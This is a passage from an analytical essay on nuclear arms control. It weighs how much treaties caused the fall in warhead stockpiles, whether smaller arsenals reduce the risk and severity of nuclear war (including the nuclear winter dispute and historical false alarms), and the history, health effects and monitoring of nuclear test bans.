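About a third of the fall was in strategic warheads, the only class that the START treaties covered. If treaties caused all of that reduction, and also the retirement of every warhead that the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty could carry (about 4,000), they would account for 22,600 warheads, or 40% of the fall. This estimate is very generous because it includes stored strategic warheads, which none of the treaties limited.

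The Soviet remainder is the least reliable number in the table. Sutyagin notes that estimates of Russia's tactical stockpile from the early 1990s differ by up to 10,000 warheads. If the true figure for 1986 was 10,000 lower, the maximum share of the fall that treaties could explain rises to 49%. The remainder may also include some spare strategic warheads.

By 2005, 73% of the fall had happened and the world total was down to 27,600. The total fell by a little over 10,000 more by 2013, and by about 5,000 between 2013 and January 2026, while New START was in force. Some of the later fall resulted from earlier decisions, because dismantling warheads is slow. Norris and Cochran estimated that about 12,000 retired Russian warheads were waiting for dismantlement at the end of 1996. The United States dismantled 1,393 warheads in 1995 and 69 in 2023.

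The American figures also show that a limit on deployed weapons can have little effect on the total stockpile. Between 1994, when START I took effect, and the 2001 deadline, the United States made its remaining cuts under the treaty. Its stockpile fell by only 4%, from 10,979 warheads to 10,526, because it stored many of the warheads it removed from missiles.

That comparison is a little unfair to START I. The two sides signed it in July 1991, and the American strategic stockpile fell from 13,395 in 1990 to 8,512 in 1993, partly in anticipation of the treaty. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives came in the same months, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. A 1993 Department of Energy fact sheet credited both "treaty obligations and unilateral commitments". The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes most of the American cut between 1990 and 1994 to the initiatives, but by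 NRDC's figures tactical weapons made up only 55% of that cut.

### Treaties, politics and information

The weapons that treaties did not limit fell more than the weapons they did, which suggests that treaties were not the main cause. American tactical warheads fell by 98% and the Soviet "tactical and other" group by 94%, while strategic warheads fell by about 75% on both sides. France, which had no treaty limits on its arsenal, fell from about 540 warheads in 1992 to about 300 in 2013, according to Kristensen and Norris. Britain's arsenal peaked at about 500 in the 1970s and was down to 225 by 2013.

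The history of tactical weapons in Europe favours the view that treaties mostly recorded what the end of the Cold War had made possible. These weapons were meant to stop or support an invasion through central Germany. They had lost most of their purpose once Germany had reunited and the Soviet army was leaving. Russia was also short of money to maintain the weapons it had inherited.

The comparison is weaker evidence against treaties than it looks, because strategic weapons kept their purpose. Each country still wanted to deter the other, so governments would have been slower to give these weapons up in any case. Treaties may have produced some of the cuts in the weapons that were hardest to cut. The INF Treaty is the most likely example, because it came before the Cold War ended.

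A third explanation is that treaties made unilateral cuts safe by letting each side see what the other had. A president who knows how many strategic missiles a rival has can safely worry less about smaller weapons. Bush made his announcement eight weeks after signing START I, and by then American inspectors had been visiting Soviet missile bases for three years. His son's cuts after 2002 also took place while START I inspections were running.

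Tactical weapons are a problem for this explanation. The United States gave up nearly all of its own without reliable figures for the Soviet stock, so detailed information about a class of weapon was not necessary for cutting it. Information probably mattered more for strategic forces, where a hidden advantage would have been more dangerous, but there is no way to measure how much.

Political change therefore looks like the main cause of the decline. The treaties' most distinctive contributions were the cuts under the INF Treaty, the removal of weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and some confidence on each side about the other's strategic forces.

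### Mueller's case against formal bargaining

The political scientist John Mueller argues, notably in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), that formal negotiations can slow reductions because governments keep unwanted weapons to trade for concessions and haggle over an exact equality that has little military meaning. They are also more cautious about a cut that a treaty will make binding than about one they could undo.

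Arms control treaties were sometimes slower than unilateral cuts, and could delay them. START I took nine years from the opening of talks to signature and over three more to enter into force, while Gorbachev answered the unilateral cuts Bush announced in 1991 by announcing his own eight days later. From 1997 to 2001, Congress barred the US government from cutting its missiles and bombers below START I levels until START II took effect, which it never did. After Congress lifted the ban, the US stockpile halved within eight years.

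Informal cuts still require both sides to agree, though. In 2013 President Barack Obama proposed that he and Russia's president simply declare a lower limit of about 1,000 deployed strategic warheads. Russia refused to consider it without also discussing missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter observe that Russia generally mistrusts informal arrangements and prefers binding ones.

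The usual reply to Mueller is that informal cuts are easier to reverse. Russia disowned its pledges in 2004 in a statement by a foreign ministry official, then called them "fully relevant" in 2018. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy, a type of weapon that Bush took off ships and submarines in 1991. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia is preparing sites for nuclear weapons in Belarus.

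So far, these reversals are still small compared with the original cuts. Russia's tactical stockpile is less than a tenth of the higher estimate for 1991. Treaty limits have also proved reversible, but a treaty gives more warning. The United States had to give six months' notice before it left the INF Treaty, whereas either government could have sent its tactical weapons back to sea without telling anyone.

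## Whether smaller arsenals make nuclear war less likely

The world has 83% fewer warheads than in 1986, but a few hundred could still destroy most of a large country's industry, so a nuclear war would not be 83% less deadly. The effect on the probability of war is less clear. Fewer weapons mean a lower risk of an accident or unauthorised use. The other routes to nuclear war depend more on whether each side's weapons could survive an attack, how quickly leaders must decide and how hostile the governments are than on the number of weapons.

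### Deaths by number of warheads and target

In the 1960s American officials calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people in the Soviet Union, 15% of its population, and destroy 59% of its industry, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. A second hundred would raise those shares only to 21% and 72%. The Pentagon thought being able to kill 20 to 25% of the population and destroy half the industry was enough for deterrence.

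Each additional warhead adds less damage because an attacker who wants to destroy cities hits the largest ones first. Leitenberg (2026) points out that cities cannot move, so the list of targets stays much the same whatever the size of the arsenal. Cutting warheads spares the smallest cities first, and the cuts must be very deep to spare the largest.

The choice of target can matter more than the number of warheads. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces a Cold War study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, covers a Soviet attack on American missile silos alone. Two 550-kiloton warheads per silo would have killed 1 to 3% of Americans, depending on whether they all exploded in the air or some exploded on the ground, which creates more fallout. With 3-megaton warheads, the share rose to 8 to 10%. The United States had 1,054 silos, so about 2,100 warheads aimed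 at them would have killed a smaller share of the attacked country's population than 200 aimed at Soviet cities.

In 2022 Xia and colleagues added famine to the count. They simulated the food supply after six wars of different sizes, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, reprint the results:

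| Warheads used | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Famine deaths by end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

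The largest war uses 4,400 warheads, mostly against the United States, Russia, China and American allies. The other five are between India and Pakistan. Cutting the number of warheads by 89%, from 4,400 to 500, reduces total deaths by only 53%. That comparison is rough because the wars hit different countries. But in earlier calculations by some of the same scientists, which compare attacks on a single country, soot also falls more slowly than the number of warheads. The first 547 warheads on Russia's most populous areas would produce half as much soot as 2,000.

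These famine figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops, that only half of livestock feed goes to people, and that survivors eat a minimum diet while everyone else gets nothing. ALLFED, a charity that studies food supply in disasters, has looked at crops and other foods that could still be produced in a nuclear winter. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* reviews this work, which suggests that trade and adaptation could prevent many of the deaths, though nobody has yet run field trials under such conditions. However, the simulations leave out radiation, ozone loss and the collapse of governments, which could add to the death toll.

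The 4,400-warhead war is also larger than today's forces could readily fight, since 4,012 warheads are deployed worldwide. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, uses 2,000 warheads in its largest scenario. It reports that a country would more likely fire about half its arsenal than all of it.

### The dispute over soot

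Whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter depends largely on how high the soot rises. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere in about a week, but particles that reach the stratosphere, above the weather, can last for years. Dark smoke also absorbs sunlight, which warms it and makes it rise further. The National Academies cite the Australian wildfires as an example, whose smoke rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020.

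Most famine studies start with the soot already high in the atmosphere. Eos, an earth science magazine, described a simulation of a large war in which temperatures fell to almost 10°C below normal after two or three years, and the sunlight reaching the ground dropped by about 75%.

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modelled the fires as well. They work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. They simulated India and Pakistan each exploding fifty 15-kiloton weapons, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot at an altitude of 9 to 13 kilometres, they got roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. But when they simulated the fires, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres and soon washed out.

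Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos model had too little fuel and too much wind, stopped too early, and left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in a rising plume. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues simulated more fuel loads and defended the wind speed and the length of the runs. They agreed that condensation needed more research, which matters because the National Academies report that it can raise a plume by several kilometres. They also agreed that their simulated fire was not a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air inwards, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in the concrete centres of Indian and Pakistani cities.

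The amount of fuel probably matters most. Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, simulated the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. With 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre, they found no global effect. With 16 grams and a hundred simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier work. Local conditions can make a large difference. In 1945, the fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of the fire at Hiroshima, possibly because there was less to burn and hills shielded part of the city.

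Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes the split to institutional interests, with university scientists finding severe effects and weapons laboratories playing them down. This explanation has some merit, but the Livermore results don't fit it well, since they support either side depending on the fuel. The university group also has its own commitments, as it campaigns openly to abolish nuclear weapons. The National Academies did no modelling and did not rank the studies. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

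The dispute affects how much deep cuts would help. If 100 small weapons can cause a famine, an arsenal of a few hundred still threatens the whole world. If only a much larger war could cause one, cutting to a few hundred would remove most of the danger to countries outside the war. Reisner and colleagues studied only the small war, so their result is no evidence that a war with thousands of larger weapons would have little effect on the climate.

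### Routes to nuclear war

A smaller arsenal affects each route to war differently:

| Route | Likely effect of fewer warheads | What usually matters more |
|---|---|---|
| First strike in a crisis | Could go either way | Whether enough weapons would survive to retaliate |
| Escalation from a conventional war | Small, unless the cuts remove weapons near the front | Politics, war aims and military plans |
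| False alarm | Small | Quality of warning systems and time to decide |
| Accidental explosion | Roughly proportional | Weapon design and how crews handle weapons |
| Unauthorised use | Roughly proportional to the number of dispersed weapons | Electronic locks and who holds the codes |

The number of weapons matters most for accidents. If each of *N* weapons has a small independent chance *q* of exploding by accident in a given year, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, or approximately *Nq*. Scrapping 80% of the weapons removes about 80% of the risk if the scrapped weapons were as accident-prone as the rest. But changes in handling can reduce the risk as much. In 1968, after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, while its stockpile was still close to its all-time peak. An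 accidental explosion would also not necessarily start a war.

The yearly risk of nuclear war from a false alarm is the number of serious alarms per year multiplied by the chance that a leader responds to one by launching. Neither factor depends directly on how many warheads exist. A leader whose missiles are in vulnerable silos has minutes to choose between firing them and possibly losing them, while one with submarines at sea can wait to see whether anything explodes. China has kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles, which makes a hasty launch very difficult. Kristensen and Korda report that China is now developing an early-warning system and may have put a small number of warheads on missiles. These changes could expose it to false alarms even if its arsenal stopped growing.

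### Four close calls

One of the best-known close calls offers a rough test of how much the size of an arsenal matters. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some crew members' later accounts, the captain considered firing it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. The United States had about 25,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300, but this danger came from a single torpedo. Cuts would have reduced it only if they had included that kind of weapon, as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives did three decades later.

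On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training programme appeared on the live screens of the American warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. The mistake could have happened with an arsenal of any size.

The false alarm of 26 September 1983 complicates the case for deep cuts. Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. If the United States had owned only fifty missiles, an attack with five would have been easier to believe. *Darkness* (Hallam 2023) credits Petrov with having "singlehandedly prevented World War III". That overstates his role, because the decision to launch belonged to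 people well above him, and they might also have doubted the warning.

In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the operators. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin, whose portable command terminal was activated for the first time in a real alert. The Cold War was over by then, and the American stockpile was less than half its 1986 size. Neither change prevented the alarm, though friendlier relations may have made Yeltsin less inclined to believe it.

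These cases cover only false alarms and a commander acting alone. They give no evidence about the wars that large arsenals may have deterred.

### Would deep cuts tempt an attacker?

Opponents of deep cuts argue that a small arsenal is easier to destroy in one blow. A fairly small number of surviving weapons can be enough to deter an attacker. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, rejected air force proposals for a force that could disarm the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, one reason was that about 100 Soviet intercontinental weapons would survive such an attack in 1968. A country that had only 100 weapons to begin with would fall below that number if an attack destroyed any of them.

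How nuclear weapons are deployed can matter more than how many there are. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, ten on each of 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker can fire three warheads at every silo. The chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so on average less than one missile survives, and the attacker still has 700 warheads. Now suppose both countries cut to 100 missiles with one warhead each. An attacker that fires everything leaves about 20 enemy missiles intact and has none left itself, so both countries have much less reason to strike first.

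Smaller arsenals are also more sensitive to cheating. If two countries are each limited to 100 single-warhead missiles and one secretly keeps another 200, it can fire three at every silo and expect to destroy nearly all of the other side's missiles. If the limit were 1,000 each, the same 200 hidden missiles would leave about 168 of the other side's intact. Stricter inspections or moving missiles to submarines would help, though a small fleet may have only one submarine at sea at a time.

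A country can also protect its silo-based missiles by firing them before the enemy's warheads arrive. According to Atomic Archive, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that an American first strike would probably not destroy most Soviet ICBMs before they could be launched. But relying on early launch makes a false alarm more dangerous. If deep cuts pushed governments towards this policy, the cuts could raise the probability of war even if no one planned to start one.

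History gives some support to the fear that small arsenals invite attack, but only at very low numbers. In 1969, when China had a few dozen weapons, Soviet officials asked foreign governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but no strike followed. China then had a few hundred warheads for decades while two rivals had thousands, and neither attacked.

Deep cuts could also encourage rivals to catch up. An 80% American cut would leave 740 warheads in the stockpile, so China could match it by adding 120 instead of about 3,100. This is a good reason to include China in any deep cut, but a weaker reason to think equality would cause a war, since the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal for the last two decades of the Cold War and did not go to war with each other.

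Some advocates of the nuclear winter theory argue that a first strike that burned enough cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests, even if nobody fired back. Ross reports that they call this "self-assured destruction". Robock and colleagues believe that fear of nuclear winter helped end the arms race and has discouraged nuclear use since. They quote Reagan and Gorbachev on the subject, but concede that they cannot measure the recent effect. If they are right, cutting arsenals below the level that would cause a nuclear winter would remove one reason not to attack, but it would also make an attack much less deadly for everyone else.

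### Statistical evidence from crises

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. If this is right, a state that cut its arsenal alone might lose disputes it would otherwise have won. But the study's 52 observations are not all independent, because they count each pair of opponents twice and one side's win is usually the other's loss. Many of the crises also involve the United States, which had advantages besides its warheads. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) studied about 200 coercive threats and found that those made by nuclear states were no more successful than those made by other states.

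Kroenig argues that the state with more nuclear weapons wins more crises because it would suffer less in a war and so runs greater risks. Running those risks may make war more likely, so winning more crises does not necessarily make the world safer.

An earlier analysis had implied that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without the weapons. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) used methods better suited to rare events and found no significant difference. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other in only one conflict that scholars usually count as a war, between India and Pakistan over Kargil in 1999, and its death toll was close to the usual threshold of 1,000. One small war is too little evidence to settle whether nuclear weapons prevent wars. It is even weaker evidence on whether 500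 warheads deter as well as 5,000, which Bell and Miller did not study.

### An illustrative 80% cut

The effect of a cut in warheads on expected harm depends on how it changes the severity and probability of war, both of which are disputed. The table uses the same invented war as before, with a 0.5% chance each year and 200 million deaths, and shows the effect of an 80% cut under different assumptions. All figures are illustrative.

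| Assumption | Yearly probability | Deaths in a war | Expected deaths per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.5% | 200 million | 1,000,000 | |
| Deaths fall in proportion to warheads | 0.5% | 40 million | 200,000 | −80% |
| Largest cities remain targets | 0.5% | 120 million | 600,000 | −40% |
| Largest cities remain targets; fewer accidents and less unauthorised use | 0.42% | 120 million | 504,000 | −50% |
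| Largest cities remain targets; forces become easier to destroy | 0.9% | 120 million | 1,080,000 | +8% |

The 0.42% is based on the assumptions that accidents and unauthorised use make up a fifth of the original risk and that the cut removes 80% of that fifth. If the cut reduces the deaths in a nuclear war by 40%, it stops being worthwhile once the probability of war rises above 0.83%. Forecasters disagree so much about the real probability that nobody could detect a change of that size.

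If the famine simulations are right and the chance of war is 0.5% a year, a 500-warhead war would mean about 15 million fewer expected deaths a year than a 4,400-warhead war, even though the percentage of deaths avoided is well below 80%. In the illustrative war, halving the probability would prevent 500,000 expected deaths a year, more than an 80% cut in arsenals would prevent if the largest cities remained targets and the probability stayed the same.

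## Nuclear test bans

Test bans are the easiest nuclear measure to assess, because instruments can count explosions and measure fallout, the radioactive debris from explosions in the open air. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British testing in the air, and fallout dropped sharply within two years. The treaty did little to slow weapons development. It left underground tests legal, and the United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more than twice as many tests after it as before.

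### From Castle Bravo to the 1963 treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, and the wind carried the fallout over inhabited islands. *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks* (Simon, Bouville and Land, 2006) estimates that people on Rongelap atoll received about 2 grays of external radiation, at least a hundred times the dose from a whole-body CT scan. The fallout also reached the 23 crew of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died six months later.

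The accident made fallout a political issue around the world, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing within weeks. Much of the alarm concerned strontium-90, which the body absorbs like calcium and stores in bones and teeth. From 1958, scientists in St Louis collected thousands of baby teeth and found more strontium-90 in those from children born later in the decade.

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a complete ban. They had announced the pause separately, without a binding agreement. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 and the next month exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The two biggest years of atmospheric testing by total explosive power were 1962 and 1961, according to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a review by the UN's scientific committee on radiation.

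The talks on a complete ban failed over inspections. Seismometers could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only three. Detecting tests in the air did not require inspections, because aircraft outside the testing country could collect the debris. After the Cuban Missile Crisis the governments left underground tests out of the talks and agreed in less than two weeks to ban all others. President Kennedy won over his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests.

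### Test counts and fallout

States carried out about 550 nuclear tests by the end of 1962 and about 1,500 afterwards. Counts vary slightly, mainly because some include safety trials with little or no nuclear yield.

| | Tests in the air or under water | Last such test | Underground tests | Last test of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 1962 | 839, including 24 with Britain | 1992 |
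| Soviet Union | 219 | 1962 | 496 | 1990 |
| Britain | 21 | 1958 | Counted with the United States | 1991 |
| France | 50 | 1974 | 160 | 1996 |
| China | 23 | 1980 | 22 | 1996 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | | 11 | 2017 |

France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty and exploded almost 70 more devices in the air. Those tests had a combined yield of about 30 megatons, or 7% of the 440 megatons that all countries exploded in the atmosphere.

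Strontium-90 fallout dropped sharply within a few years of the last large tests. Debris from a big explosion can stay in the stratosphere for a year or more, so the amount reaching the ground peaked in 1963, after the testing had stopped. By 1967 the yearly deposit in the northern hemisphere was less than a tenth of that peak. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout has fallen from about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, roughly 5% of the natural background, to about 0.005 millisieverts.

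Carbon-14 shows the same turning point but declined more slowly. Neutrons from the explosions turned nitrogen in the air into this radioactive form of carbon. Graven, Keeling and Rogelj (2020), in *Changes to Carbon Isotopes in Atmospheric CO2 Over the Industrial Era*, report that in 1964 and 1965 the proportion of carbon-14 in atmospheric carbon dioxide was 60 to 100% above its natural level. By 2015 the excess was about 1.5%. Oceans and plants had absorbed most of the excess, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains no carbon-14, had diluted the rest. Hardly any had decayed, since carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,700 years. The treaty contributed by preventing the parties from adding more.

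### The health damage avoided

Estimates of the lives saved by test bans range from thousands to millions. The highest come from *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers 2021), a study of the tests the United States held in the Nevada desert between 1951 and 1958. High winds carried debris across the country, and much of it came down wherever it rained. Cows ate contaminated grass, and radioactive iodine passed into their milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it.

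Meyers used this accident of weather as a natural experiment. He compared death rates in 2,949 counties before and after each county's first heavy fallout, with counties that had not yet received any as the control group. The heavy fallout was followed by about 359,600 additional deaths over ten years, 80,900 of them from cancer. Deaths from car accidents and influenza, which fallout should not affect, did not change significantly. A second method, based on average fallout over five-year periods, produced estimates of 87,700 to 279,900 additional deaths.

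To estimate the treaty's effect, Meyers assumed that deaths rise in proportion to explosive power. The Nevada air tests in his data totalled 992 kilotons, and the underground tests there from 1963 to 1992 totalled 34,328 kilotons, 34.6 times as much. Multiplying the second method's range by 34.6 gives 3 to 9.7 million American lives saved. World Beyond War's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* reported that an earlier version of the study estimated 11.7 to 24 million.

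The estimate in the millions is not a credible forecast of what would have happened without the treaty. Officials kept the Nevada air tests small, the largest being 74 kilotons, and tested bombs of a megaton or more in the Pacific. The United States would not have exploded 34 megatons in the open air near Las Vegas. Meyers himself notes that moving underground probably allowed larger tests, and that growing evidence of harm would have made air tests in Nevada politically untenable.

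Simon and colleagues used the more conventional method of multiplying estimated radiation doses by the cancer risk per unit of dose, which researchers know mainly from medical patients and survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. They estimate that external radiation from Nevada and global fallout will eventually cause about 22,000 cancers in the United States, half of them fatal. They estimate that radioactive iodine from Nevada adds about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with an uncertainty range of 11,300 to 212,000, but fewer than one in ten thyroid cancers is fatal.

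These central estimates imply that all atmospheric testing caused fewer than 20,000 American deaths. If the nuclear powers had repeated their entire pre-treaty programme, it would have killed about as many Americans again. The worldwide toll would have been several times larger, because the biggest tests spread fallout around the northern hemisphere.

Part of the disagreement comes from Meyers counting deaths from every cause, which gives a total more than four times his own figure for cancer. Fallout may damage health in ways that the cancer models omit, or the counties may have differed in ways he didn't account for. A study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rise with exposure even at low dose rates, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear worker data examined in new low-dose radiation health effects study* (2023). That finding supports the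 assumption that small doses are harmful, but it doesn't explain the non-cancer deaths that make up most of Meyers's total.

Fallout also appears to have harmed children before birth. *This Is Only a Test?* (Black, Bütikofer and colleagues, 2013) studied Norwegians born between 1956 and 1966, when winds brought debris from Soviet tests in the Arctic. It matched readings from 13 monitoring stations to the place and month of each birth and compared children born in the same municipality at different times. An increase of one standard deviation in airborne radiation during the third and fourth months of pregnancy lowered men's IQ scores at about 18 by roughly one point. A similar increase in radiation on the ground reduced men's education by 0.08 years and women's by 0.1 years.

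Exposure before conception had no such effect, and the IQ result held when Black and colleagues compared siblings. The timing also fits what doctors know about brain development. *Chernobyl's Subclinical Legacy*, a study of 562,637 Swedes, found a similar pattern after the 1986 reactor accident, with the worst school results among those exposed 8 to 25 weeks after conception. Fallout reached millions of pregnancies, so the total harm could be large even though one IQ point is a small loss for one person.

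### The treaty and the earlier pause

While it lasted, the informal testing pause of 1958 to 1961 reduced fallout as effectively as the treaty did. Black and colleagues report that Norway received almost no fallout from the second half of 1959 until late 1961. Fallout then peaked in 1962 and 1963 and fell to very little from 1964. The pause ended after less than three years, but none of the treaty's three original parties has tested in the atmosphere in the 63 years since the treaty.

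The treaty does not account for all 63 years without a US or Soviet atmospheric test. Both countries had finished large test series by the end of 1962 and had not tested in the atmosphere for seven months when they signed. They might have tested only underground for a while without a treaty, though the events of 1961 suggest that either could have resumed atmospheric testing at short notice.

France and China, which did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, are the closest comparison group. France stopped its atmospheric tests in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980. Public pressure can therefore end atmospheric testing even when a country hasn't signed a treaty. If the superpowers would have followed the same timetable without the treaty, it ended their atmospheric tests 11 to 17 years earlier. The comparison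 is loose, since France and China were still developing their first hydrogen bombs in the 1960s and had more to learn from testing, but the superpowers' tests were also far larger.

### From a size limit to a complete ban

The next agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they would observe the limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990 because they disagreed about how to measure yields.

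Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, and the relationship depends on the local rock. With yield *Y* in kilotons, commonly used formulas are:

*Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y*

*Eastern Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y*

A legal 150-kiloton test at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan would register a seismic magnitude of about 6.1. Applying the formula for the Nevada test site to that reading would give a yield of more than 450 kilotons and suggest that the Soviet Union had cheated. Some American officials made accusations on roughly this basis in the 1980s. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped settle the argument.

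Testing stopped country by country as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and Britain in 1991. The US Congress imposed a pause in 1992, which President Clinton extended. France broke its own pause with six tests in 1995 and 1996, despite worldwide protests, and China held its last test in July 1996. That September the UN General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) by 158 votes to 3.

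The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises take this to mean a ban on any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). "Subcritical" experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction, remain legal.

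The treaty has never entered into force because all 44 countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors must ratify it, which is an unusually hard condition. The negotiators wanted to bind every state that might plausibly test, but the rule also lets any one of them block the treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. In September 2026, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported the 179th ratification, but the treaty still cannot enter into force without those nine countries.

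### How the monitoring network detects a test

A global network has been running provisionally for years despite the treaty's legal status. Its design calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, most of which are working. The stations use four methods:

- Seismometers record vibrations from underground explosions.
- Underwater microphones listen for explosions at sea.
- Infrasound sensors pick up very low-frequency sound from explosions in the air.
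- Air samplers collect radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases.

Analysts locate a suspected underground test from the times at which seismic waves reach several stations, then compare types of wave to tell whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compression waves but relatively weak surface waves, whereas an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault and usually produces stronger surface waves. Seismic data alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. The best evidence that it was is radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak through cracks in the rock and drift for thousands of kilometres.

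North Korea's nuclear explosions have been the only real tests of the monitoring system this century. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. The network was only partly built, but more than 20 of its seismic stations detected the explosion, and a station in northern Canada found radioactive xenon two weeks later. The network also recorded the other five explosions, the largest of which, in 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1. But it found no radioactive xenon after the 2009 test, so it could not directly confirm that the explosion was nuclear.

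North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests, so detecting them is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch a state that tries to hide one. The best-known way to hide a test is to explode the device in a large underground cavity, which can reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70. A one-kiloton test could then look like an explosion of about 14 tonnes, similar to a mine blast. In 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such muffled tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The CTBT would allow short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only after it enters into force.

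### The effect on weapons development

The 1963 treaty did little to slow the superpowers' weapons programmes, because most design work could continue with underground tests. These tests supported the new generation of small warheads that made MIRVs possible, and every type of warhead in the American arsenal today dates from after the treaty. The ban did stop tests of the largest bombs and experiments on how high-altitude explosions affect radars and missiles.

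The CTBT probably had more effect, even without legal force. France and China hurried to finish their tests before it opened for signature, which suggests they expected it to constrain them. India and Pakistan each announced tests in 1998 and then stopped, although neither has signed. Only North Korea has openly tested since. The end of the Cold War and the cost of testing also contributed to the decline in testing, and the American, Russian and British pauses began before negotiators wrote the treaty.

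A complete ban makes it hard to develop new designs with confidence, especially for countries that have tested little. China has conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban preserves much of the American lead in test data. A ban does not stop a country from building more weapons of a design it has already tested. China, for example, has kept enlarging its arsenal without openly testing since 1996. A ban also does not prevent a country from building its first bomb, since the United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima without testing that design.

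The bans' clearest reduction in expected harm came from the 1963 treaty, which prevented deaths that testing would have caused in peacetime. Any effect on the probability or severity of nuclear war was indirect, through the weapons that states did not develop and the improvement in relations after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and nobody has measured it.

### The testing dispute of 2025 and 2026

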